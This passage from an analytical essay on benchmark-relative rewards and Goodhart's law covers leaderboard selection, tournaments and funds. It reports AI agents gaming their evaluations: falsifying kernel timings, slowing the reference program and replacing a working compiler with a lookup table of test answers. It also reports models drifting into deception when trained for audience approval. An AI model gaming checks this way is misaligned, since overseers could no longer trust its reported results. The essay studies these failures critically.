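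The score itself still includes an ordinary benchmark, however. Lin and colleagues use a hidden baseline, which is an optimised program's running time, to set the middle of the scale:

score = (baseline - limit) / ((own time - limit) + (baseline - limit))

The table shows the scores for a limit of 50, with two possible baselines.

| Own time | Score with baseline 100 | Score with baseline 80 |
|---|---|---|
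| 100 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 75 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 60 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A kernel's score depends on the baseline unless the kernel reaches the limit. Lin and colleagues plan to replace baselines as better programs appear, so scores from different releases will not be comparable. But the agent cannot slow the baseline during the test, because the harness reports the kernel's absolute time and calculates the score afterwards.

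The agent can still falsify its own time. While Lin and colleagues were using agents to produce the baselines, their checks flagged 14.5 percent of submissions as hacks. A hack missed at this stage would have lowered everyone else's score. With a limit of 50, a false baseline of 55 would reduce the score of a legitimate kernel with a time of 75 from 0.67 to 0.17. A person therefore has to review each program before it becomes a new baseline.

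The limit helps expose false times, because a reported time below it means that either the kernel or the limit is wrong. Lin and colleagues treat such cases as a reason to investigate. They acknowledge that their limit ignores the values in the data, so a legitimate program that exploits a pattern in those values might run faster than the limit. A more modest hack would not be caught this way. A kernel with a true time of 150 and a reported time of 60 would score 0.83, and its reported time would still be above the limit.

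Without the side-by-side comparison, chance variations in speed no longer cancel out, so Lin and colleagues fix the chip's clock frequency and clear its cache before each timed run. Their harness forbids the extra work queues that the CUDA-L1 programs exploited. This rule may prevent a legitimate kernel from using a technique that the baseline used, so some protections against hacking favour the baseline.

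### Rewards for improving on oneself

Some training methods use the agent's own earlier attempt as the benchmark. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues introduced SCoRe, which has a model answer a question and then try to correct its answer. If the two attempts earn r₁ and r₂, and training adds a bonus of α times the improvement, the total is

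r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ - r₁) = (1 - α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂

When α is above 1, the first attempt has a negative weight. The next table shows the effect, with a right answer scored as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Total with α = 0.5 | Total with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2.0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1.5 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.5 | -1 |

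With α = 2, a model that could answer correctly at once gets more reward by making a mistake and then correcting it. A small α avoids this but weakens the incentive to learn self-correction. To address this, SCoRe begins training with a stage that rewards the second attempt and penalizes the model if its first attempt moves away from what the original model would have written, as it would if the model made that attempt worse.

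Another option is to reward each step for its improvement on the previous one, starting from a point the agent did not choose. If that starting point is worth r₀, the rewards for two attempts add up to (r₁ - r₀) + (r₂ - r₁) = r₂ - r₀. The first attempt's score, r₁, cancels, so the agent cannot gain by making that attempt worse. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of this kind for each segment of a model's reasoning, based on how much the segment changes the chance of a correct final answer. The terms cancel only if every step has the same weight and the estimates of this chance are consistent.

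Improvement is also harder to manipulate when the starting point is fixed. Tam and colleagues compared ways of managing agents' memory while the agents revised their solutions 50 or 100 times. Every agent began each task from the same deliberately weak solution, and its best valid attempt determined its result, so it gained nothing by making a poor early attempt.

### Paying for the gap between two learners

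In regret-based training, a third party chooses the conditions under which an agent is compared with its benchmark. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED, in which one learned agent designs environments, such as mazes, and two others, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve them. The designer's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's.

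| Maze | Antagonist's score | Protagonist's score | Designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A designer rewarded only for the protagonist's failures would build impossible mazes. Rewarding the designer for the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's removes that incentive and favours mazes from which the protagonist can still learn. The learners run in separate copies of the maze, so in any given maze neither can gain by lowering the other's score, but the designer affects both scores.

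The antagonist is meant to stand in for the best possible player. If both learners fail in a solvable maze, the gap between their scores is zero and the designer has no reason to keep using the maze, although the protagonist could learn something there. Luck can also create a gap. Suppose the designer's reward is the antagonist's best score in four runs minus the protagonist's average. If both learners succeed half the time, the antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 0.94, so the designer receives 0.44 on average even though the players are equally skilled. The designer can therefore get more reward from an environment where success depends on chance than from one that tests skill.

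Even an exact measure of regret can lead the designer to choose environments from which the protagonist can learn nothing more. Suppose a maze's goal is hidden on the left or the right, and the protagonist has no way to tell which. A player who knew that particular maze would always succeed, but the protagonist can succeed only half the time, so the regret stays at 0.5 however long it trains. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that training can stagnate when the designer keeps returning to such cases, and proposed a method that keeps reducing regret in other environments.

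Later methods often dropped the antagonist and estimated regret from the protagonist's own results. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) reports that these estimates were poor at identifying environments that the agent could solve sometimes but not always. The paper selects such environments directly, using the score p(1 - p), where p is the agent's success rate. The score is highest when p is one half and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. It does not distinguish a half-learned skill from a coin toss, so the hidden goal would get the highest possible score.

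### Markets that react to the agent

Neagu and colleagues assumed that their trading agents were too small to move prices. Suppose instead that a large fund, also rewarded for beating buy-and-hold, owns an asset priced at 100 and sells everything at an average of 97.5, and that the sale permanently lowers the price to 95. The fund loses 2.5 percent and buy-and-hold loses 5 percent, so the fund's excess return is about 2.6 percent. If the fund had kept its holding, the price would have stayed at 100 and the excess return would have been zero, so the reward favours selling even though it loses the client money.

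*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tests whether an agent can learn to profit from its own effect on prices. The agent tries to make cash rather than beat an index, but the large fund would need the same ability. In the simulated market, the agent trades for 21 periods and must start and finish with no holding. A trade of size v moves the price permanently by an amount proportional to v^0.1, so a trade 1,000 times larger moves it only about twice as far. Buying in many small trades therefore raises the price more than selling the same amount in a few large trades lowers it. The agent also pays an extra cost proportional to v², which discourages very large trades.

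Under the model's formulas, a good plan is to buy about 0.18 units in each of the first 18 periods and sell everything in the last three. The expected profit is only about 0.001 in the model's units of money. At the highest volatility, a single run's profit has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the average of 1,000 runs has a standard error more than four times the expected profit. Tsaknaki and colleagues found no significant profit at that volatility, even with strategies calculated from the true formulas.

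In Neagu and colleagues' experiments at intermediate volatility, an agent trained with the DDPG algorithm learned to manipulate the price profitably after 500 practice runs. It also earned more than a method that was given the form of the price equation but estimated its parameters from simulated trades. At low volatility those estimates were accurate, and the equation-based method did better than the agent.

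After training, the agent bought for 20 periods and sold everything in the last. This pattern is weaker evidence that the agent discovered the manipulation than it looks, because the reward formula favoured buying at each step, and reversing the sign of one term made the agent sell first. The profit in separate test runs is better evidence. The experiment has no other traders who might notice the pattern and trade against it, so it gives little evidence of how often such manipulation would succeed in a real market.

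### Sabotage between contestants

Economists call actions that lower a rival's output sabotage. In a contest decided by the difference between scores, raising one's own score by 1 has the same effect as lowering every rival's by 1. Among n equal contestants, slightly lowering one rival's score therefore adds only 1/(n - 1) as much to the saboteur's chance of winning as raising her own score by the same amount. The fraction is 1 with a single opponent and one quarter with four. The same fraction appeared as the negative weight in GRPO because there, too, each rival is only one part of the comparison. A kernel is compared with a single reference program, so slowing that program brings the full benefit.

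*Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) adds sabotage to the tournament model. A larger gap between the prizes makes both effort and sabotage more rewarding. A company whose employees can harm each other's work may therefore prefer more equal pay, even though they will then work less hard. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2011) reports a laboratory test of this prediction, in which people's effort and sabotage both rose with the gap. They sabotaged less when the instructions called it sabotage, an effect that simple tournament models do not include.

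Sabotage can also remove the extra effort that a contest is meant to produce. In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2010), Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm paid people for real work, either by the piece or by rank, and in some sessions let them assess each other's output. Pay by rank raised effort only when workers did not assess each other. When they did, they were more likely to mark each other down under pay by rank, and they worked less because they expected their rivals to mark them down.

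## How the signal loses information under optimisation

Investors who pick the top-ranked fund and companies that pick the top-ranked language model both treat rank as evidence of skill. Rank becomes weaker evidence once agents optimise for it, even if they break no rules.

Suppose one contestant in ten is skilled. The skilled have a mean result of 1 and the rest a mean of 0, all with a standard deviation of 1, and a contestant passes by scoring above 2. A skilled contestant passes with probability Φ(-1), or 0.159, and an unskilled one with probability Φ(-2), or 0.0228. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone who passed is skilled is

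(0.1 × 0.159) / (0.1 × 0.159 + 0.9 × 0.0228) ≈ 0.44

Contestants whose mean is below the pass mark can raise their chance of passing by tripling their standard deviation. If only the unskilled do this, they pass 25 percent of the time, and the probability that someone who passed is skilled falls to 0.07. This is lower than the 0.10 for a contestant picked at random, so passing has become evidence against skill. If the skilled do it too, the probability is 0.14.

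An organiser who suspects that too many winners are lucky might raise the pass mark. The table shows the share of successful contestants who are skilled.

| Pass mark | Nobody gambles | Only the unskilled gamble | Everyone gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% | 12% |
| 2 | 44% | 7% | 14% |
| 3 | 65% | 1.6% | 15% |
| 4 | 83% | 0.2% | 16% |

Raising the mark works well if nobody gambles but backfires if only the unskilled do, because they then get nearly all the extreme scores. When only the unskilled gamble, a score of about 1.1 is the best evidence of skill, with a 26 percent probability that the scorer is skilled, and a score of 4 is among the worst. A judge who knows how the unskilled behave can therefore do better with the scores themselves than with ranks, which don't show this difference.

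### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants by how the link between a metric and its goal breaks. Each has a counterpart when performance is measured against a benchmark or a peer group.

| Variant | Cause of the collapse | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the metric also selects for noise | A lucky contestant finishes first |
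| Extremal | The old relationship fails at extreme values | A fund with a hidden crash risk has a Sharpe ratio of 7 |
| Causal | Acting on the metric breaks its link to the goal | A program slows the reference it is timed against |
| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals exploits the metric | An unskilled manager imitates a skilled one's record to earn fees |

The regressional variant arises even when the metric is just the goal plus random noise. If quality and noise both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, contestants who score 3 have an average quality of 1.5. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact metric can avoid this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, since a judge can use Bayes' rule to discount each score. The discount gives the right estimate of quality, but it can change the ranking only if some contestants' noise has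 a wider spread than others'. For example, a score of 4 from a contestant whose noise has a standard deviation of 3 implies an average quality of only 0.4, while a score of 2 from one whose noise has a standard deviation of 1 implies 1. A judge who knew each contestant's variance could therefore remove most of the advantage of gambling.

Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because the relationship between the measure and the goal can change abruptly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for. A higher Sharpe ratio usually reflects better performance among ordinary funds, but a ratio of 7, like the crash fund's, is more likely to reflect a concealed risk.

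*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the causal variant from language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because having more to say increases both length and quality. A reward model may then learn to give longer answers higher scores, and training against it produces longer answers that are no better.

Manheim and Garrabrant attribute the first three variants to the choices of whoever uses the metric, and the fourth, the adversarial variant, to the actions of someone else. When rewards are relative to a benchmark, the agent is usually the one acting, so many of these cases are strictly adversarial, and the agent uses one of the other three mechanisms to carry them out. For example, an agent rewarded for writing code that runs faster than a reference program can collect the reward by slowing the reference program, which is a causal manipulation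 of the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

### Errors with heavy tails

In later theory, how much true quality remains when selection becomes extreme depends on the error in the metric, especially on whether it has a heavy tail. This means that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. A very large sum of heavy-tailed values usually comes from one enormous value.

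*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a metric equal to the goal plus an error. If the error is normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, Goodhart's law is strong, and among the highest scores on the metric, higher scores go with lower values of the goal.

A small example produces the same reversal. Suppose the quality of a model's answers and the grader's ordinary error both follow a standard normal distribution. For one answer in a thousand, a flaw in the grader adds 20 points in place of the ordinary error. The answers that hit this flaw have an average quality of 0.

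| Minimum score for selection | Average quality without the flaw | Average quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 3.15 | 0.03 |

Moderate selection still works, because good answers far outnumber those that hit the flaw. With a minimum score of 6, almost every selected answer hits the flaw, and average quality returns to what it would be without selection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more generally that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of selected answers returns to the unselected average as the threshold rises. If the error instead has a light enough tail, and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

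Designers who train language models on human feedback usually add a penalty for straying from the original model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' answer probabilities. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when rewards have a heavy tail. Suppose the original model gets a reward above t with probability 1/t². A new model that raises this probability to 10/t, and otherwise behaves as before, adds at least 10 to its average reward. The KL divergence is about 0.08 if t is 1,000 and only 0.00015 if t is a million. The new model can therefore get a high average reward with almost no penalty by very rarely exploiting a huge error in the reward, while its answers are on average no better than the original's.

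Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two openly available reward models looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. If 1 percent of answers had used the highest-scoring input they found, the average reward would have risen by only about 0.02, for a KL divergence of about 13. They could not search all possible texts, so a rarer and larger error may exist.

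Light-tailed errors do not guarantee a good result if they depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which quality is standard normal, answers within 1 point of the average get a normal error with a variance of 4, and all other answers get no error. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected answers goes to 0, even though no error has a heavy tail. Selection fails for the same reason in the contest where only unskilled contestants gamble, because their scores are the noisiest. The assumption that error is independent of quality is doubtful for any agent that can choose its own variance.

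A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. A win signal is bounded, but an average speedup is not. If a model used the 93,862-fold kernel hack in one answer out of a thousand, its mean speedup would rise by about 94. Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding a reward also has a drawback. Financial returns have heavy tails, and a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to limit the size of an extreme loss.

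### The best of many tries

Selection can also inflate a score when every try is equally good. If results are normally distributed, the best of n independent tries is, on average, above the mean by the following number of standard deviations.

| Number of draws | 2 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess of the best | 0.56 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of draws, but a developer who publishes only the best draw gets it without improving the model. If the draws also differ in true quality, part of the excess is real. Suppose the variants of a language model have true leaderboard scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance in the voting adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. The best of 27 measured scores will be about 28 points above the variants' average, but new votes will put that variant only about 14 points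 above it.

The number 27 comes from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They studied Chatbot Arena, as LM Arena was then known, using records of about 2 million comparisons between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. In a smaller sample collected from the site between January and March 2025, they found models that developers were testing under anonymous labels. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. The Arena published a score only for models that became public, so a developer could test many variants and release the best.

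Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200. On the Arena's scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the votes. They report a gain of roughly 100 points from 10 variants in one part of the paper, and roughly 50 points from 20 variants in another. Under the normal model, these gains imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, so they cannot describe the same family.

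Their experiments on the real leaderboard are more informative. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. Four other models ranked between them. If the margins are 95 percent intervals, the scores of identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. But a developer who publishes the better of two such scores gains about 6 points on average from luck alone. Two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

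Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

### The operators' reply

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation used an arbitrarily chosen spread. Its own analysis estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes inflates a score by around 11 points, and that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. This estimate is plausible. With 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, chance alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. Arena also replied, correctly, that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, but this does not answer the objection, because a developer who picks the highest score benefits from this kind of noise.

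Arena added that any larger gain has to come from a better model and that a leaderboard should help developers find their best one. A variant that suits the voters but is no better elsewhere keeps its advantage even after fresh votes remove the effect of luck. In April 2025, the Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was customised for human preference, in a statement reproduced on a blog by the programmer Willison (2025). They added the publicly available version and promised to revise their policy. Willison was disappointed by their first response to *The Leaderboard Illusion* because it did not address the fact that developers could hide their weaker scores.

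Testing more variants also gives developers more data, because they receive the prompts that users send to their models. Singh and colleagues increased their share of the prompts from 5.9 to 19.4 percent by running three variants instead of one. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0 to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the gain doesn't show how the model would do with human voters.

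LMArena has since changed its rules. Under the policy it updated in September 2025 (LMArena, 2025), all developers may test several variants before release, as far as capacity allows. If the votes for a model date from before its release, the site marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had asked for a published limit, such as three variants at a time, and permanent publication of every score. The policy sets no fixed limit, and LMArena still reports the results of anonymous tests to the developer in private.

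### How much selection a lead can survive

A leaderboard built on a fixed set of questions receives no new votes that could correct its scores. Outsiders also can't work out how much to subtract from a score, because they don't know how many variants a developer tried or how similar they were. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before a published lead would no longer be statistically significant.

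Two variants that make the same mistakes get nearly the same score, so testing both adds little to the chance of a lucky result. Yang and Chen find that 27 variants count as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the assumed correlation. With a single try, a lead must exceed 1.64 standard errors to pass a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. The threshold rises to about 2.3 with 5 independent tries and about 2.8 with 19.

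The correlation has to be calculated from the scores used for ranking. In one family of five related models, answers to individual questions had a pooled correlation of 0.90, but overall scores had a correlation of only 0.46. The overall score gave equal weight to a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions and a maths test with 1,319. The models were less alike on the maths test, which was much noisier and contributed about 91 percent of the variance in the overall score. When Yang and Chen treated the general-knowledge test's subjects, instead of its individual questions, as the random sample, the correlation rose to 0.92. The correction therefore depends on what we assume was sampled at random.

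The method was applied to 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by average accuracy on six tests. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was not significant even assuming that no developer had picked the best of several variants. The typical lead was only 0.17 standard errors. One of the other three leads would stop being significant if the developer had tried as few as three variants. On this leaderboard, hidden selection was a smaller problem than reading meaning into ranks that noise could have produced.

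### Public and private scores

A coding agent can make hundreds of tries at one task and keep whichever scores best on the tests it can see. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the improvement carries over to a private score. In the earlier version of the study, included as an appendix, agents optimised kernels for 43 KernelBench tasks. The public score was the kernel's speedup over the reference. The private score was the speed of training a whole model with the kernel built in. An attempt counted as reward hacking if the public score showed a speedup and the private one did not, or if the private evaluation failed.

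After 100 steps of search, the hacking rate was 70.5 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex, 81.0 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. On ten algorithm-design problems, where the private score just used more test cases, the rate was between 33 and 56 percent. On the kernel tasks, the share with a public gain exceeded the share with a private gain by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 points at step 100.

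This definition includes many cases that are not hacking in the usual sense. For example, if an operation takes up 2 percent of training time, a kernel that doubles its speed shortens training by only 1 percent, and ordinary variation in timing could hide that gain. The figures are stronger evidence that the public score stops predicting the private score than that agents cheat in three-quarters of cases.

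The researchers also had agents review their own search for signs of hacking. On the kernel tasks, two of the four review schedules cut the average hacking rate from 78.5 to about 60 percent, and the other two did not lower it. On the algorithm problems, the rate rose from 44 to 65 percent under one of the schedules that had helped on the kernel tasks.

The main version of SpecBench uses 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the private ones combine features that the written specification already requires. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the private one. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap was often large and tended to grow with the size of the program. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold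 increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Selection can discard the better program, as it did in one run where an agent had to write a C compiler. At an early step, the agent produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the private ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the private ones, and the search kept it because of its higher visible score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had expected the models of 2022 to be too weak to manipulate their metric on purpose.

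Deliberate exploits of this kind were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. In a database task, one program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the private ones, because its code for grouping rows could not use columns created by its code for joining tables. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate. They also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built without their tests, under human supervision. It still had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs. Its developers had relied on a collection of valid programs, so it had not been rewarded for rejecting invalid ones.

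More search did not close the gap on these larger tasks. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap grew in the later steps. For a search method that always kept the best visible score so far, the gap had a flatter curve but stayed above zero. The steady widening on kernels may therefore not hold for every kind of task. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one.

### Winning an audience's approval

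In many markets, an audience compares rivals but cannot check their claims. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, for three such contests: selling products, campaigning for political candidates, and posting about news on social media. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different personas, who chose between the messages without seeing the source material. The model then learned to imitate the message that the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

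The trained models competed against their untrained versions on new material, and GPT-4o checked all the messages for misleading content. The table gives results for text feedback, where the gain is the win rate minus 50 percent.

| Model and task | Gain in percentage points | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | +0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
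| Llama, sales | +5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | +3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | +4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | +7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | +2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across both training methods, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In the two exceptions, disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell while its win rate rose, so winning more approval did not always require more deception.

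El and Zou tested one case with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. At least for sales, then, the gain in approval was not limited to simulated customers.

The increases in deception vary greatly in strength. El and Zou report them mainly as relative changes, which makes small ones look large. Each test set had 1,024 items, so the 14 percent rise in misrepresentation for Llama is about three more messages, which could easily be chance. The rise in disinformation for Qwen on social media, from about 17 messages to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance. The counts also depend on a language model's judgements, though El and Zou had people check its accuracy.

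The experiment does not isolate the effect of competition. Both messages in each training pair came from the same model, and no model was trained on the audience's ratings of single messages for comparison. An audience that can't check facts may reward an invented claim whether it compares messages or rates them one at a time. Giving the simulated customers the product descriptions would test whether they favour deceptive messages only because they can't check the claims.

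## When the agent cannot observe the benchmark

A designer worried about gambling or copying might try to hide the benchmark until the agent has finished. Many agents already work without seeing the benchmark. A language model may write its answer before anyone samples the rival answer it has to beat, and competition organisers often keep their final test questions secret.

An agent can be ignorant in three ways. It may not know the value the benchmark will take. For example, a fund manager in June does not know the index's return for the year. It may not know the distribution behind that value, such as how good its rivals usually are. Or it may not know the scoring rule that converts its result and the benchmark's into a reward. Hiding the value rules out some strategies, but an agent that knows or guesses the distribution still has a reason to choose the variance of its own result.

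### The benchmark's distribution as a utility function

In expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, an agent gives every outcome x a number U(x), its utility, and picks the option with the highest average utility. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, prove that an agent trying to beat a hidden benchmark does the same thing. Let U(x) be the probability that B is at most x, which is the benchmark's cumulative distribution function. If B is independent of X, an agent that ends with x has matched or beaten the benchmark with probability U(x). Averaging over everything the agent might end with gives

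P(X ≥ B) = E[U(X)]

When ties have probability zero, this also equals P(X > B). Maximising the chance of beating the benchmark is therefore the same as maximising expected utility, with the benchmark's distribution function as the utility function.

Conversely, any continuous, increasing utility function with a highest and a lowest value can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which makes it the distribution function of some benchmark. In *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) extend the result to agents who act on their own subjective probabilities. They conclude that nobody could tell from such an agent's choices whether it maximises expected utility or its chance of meeting an uncertain target.

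The slope of U is the benchmark's probability density. Where the density rises, U gets steeper (it is convex), so a fair gamble raises the agent's chance of winning. Where the density falls, U is concave, and a fair gamble lowers that chance. If the benchmark's distribution is bell-shaped, the switch happens at its peak. In the table, B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the gamble adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability.

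| Agent's average outcome | Chance of winning without the gamble | Chance of winning with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | 16% | 42% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 58% |

An agent that cannot observe the benchmark should still gamble if it expects to be behind and play safe if it expects to be ahead.

Bordley and LiCalzi connect this curve to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice, in which people seek risk when facing losses and avoid it when facing gains. A person would behave this way if she were aiming at an uncertain target centred on what she already has. Castagnoli and Li Calzi likewise interpret risk aversion as the belief that low values of the benchmark are the most likely, though they say they find none of their interpretations of the benchmark completely convincing. The equivalence shows only that people could be choosing this way.

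### What hiding the benchmark changes

When an agent can see that B equals 10, every outcome below 10 is worthless to it and every outcome above 10 is equally good. Hiding B replaces this sudden step with a gradual curve, which weakens the incentive to gamble. In the earlier contest for the top tenth, an agent was 1.78 below the winning mark, and widening its spread raised its chance of winning 1.78 times as much as an equal increase in its mean. If the mark is hidden and normally distributed, that ratio becomes

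(mean(B) - m) × s / (s² + sd(B)²)

where m and s are the agent's own mean and standard deviation. With s = 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for the mark, the ratio falls to 0.89, so raising the mean now pays slightly better. The ratio stays positive however uncertain the mark is, and a more uncertain mark also makes the result depend more on luck.

Hiding B also stops the agent from adjusting its risk based on how it compares with B so far. This can help or harm the designer. In the next example, B is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the agent can choose between a guaranteed 5 and a gamble.

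| Gamble on offer | Agent's average outcome if it sees B | Agent's average outcome if B is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 12 with probability 40%, otherwise -2 | 4.30 | 5.00 |
| 12 with probability 55%, otherwise -6 | 4.45 | 3.90 |

An agent that sees B takes the 5 when B is 0 and gambles when B is 10. If it cannot see B, it has to choose one option for both cases. The certain 5 wins half the time, so the agent takes it over a gamble that wins 40 percent of the time but not over one that wins 55 percent. In the 55 percent case, hiding the benchmark makes the agent gamble even when B is 0 and the 5 would have won.

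In a card-guessing experiment by Brookins and colleagues, paying subjects by rank made them gather more evidence when they knew nothing about their peers. This is some evidence that hiding the benchmark can help when the agents are people.

An agent that cannot observe the benchmark can still react to its own record. A fund that has lost 15 percent by June is probably behind, even if nobody publishes the index until December. But without some other source of information, it cannot tell whether everyone is having a bad year or only the fund is.

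If the agent does not know the benchmark's distribution either, it has to rely on its beliefs. An agent that considers several distributions possible can set U equal to the average of their distribution functions, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Castagnoli and Li Calzi describe someone who wants to stay above a minimum acceptable level but is unsure where that level is.

A designer can use this uncertainty to remove the incentive to gamble. If the benchmark is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range that covers every possible outcome, U is a straight line. Suppose outcomes run from 0 to 100 and the designer draws a secret pass mark uniformly from that range. A certain score of 60 passes with probability 60 percent, and so does a coin flip between 20 and 100. The chance of passing depends only on the average score, as in the harmless case, even though the signal records only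 passes and failures. The random pass mark adds noise, so an agent that scores 90 still fails one time in ten. For the method to work, the agent must also believe that the draw is uniform.

### When the agent and the benchmark share inputs

The equivalence assumes that B is independent of X. If the same events affect both, the agent can learn about the benchmark without seeing it. In the earlier example, the outcomes of the agent and its benchmark are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 20, and have a correlation of 0.9. Once the agent knows its own result, the standard deviation of its uncertainty about B falls from 20 to 8.7. Holmström's reason for comparing workers was that they share luck, but more shared luck also makes it harder for a designer to hide the benchmark from the agent.

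The agent can also still choose its correlation with the benchmark if it knows what the benchmark is made of. A manager can buy the shares in an index without knowing the index's return. The correlation formulas given earlier hold whether or not the agent can see B, so copying the benchmark or departing from it works just as well when B is hidden.

When the outcome and the benchmark depend on some of the same factors, the same outcome can be worth different amounts in different circumstances. *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2006) gives the example of Julia, who wants the retirement investments most likely to cover her needs. Her returns depend on factors such as the business cycle, while her needs also depend on her health. A single utility curve describes her choices if her needs are independent of her returns, but otherwise each state of the economy requires a separate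 curve.

Bordley and LiCalzi show how to remove such a link in some cases. A 6 percent return may meet an investor's target when inflation is low but not when it is high. If only inflation connects her return to her target, she can adjust both for it. The adjustment doesn't change whether the return meets the target, and the two adjusted numbers are independent, so one curve is enough again.

### A contest against unseen rivals

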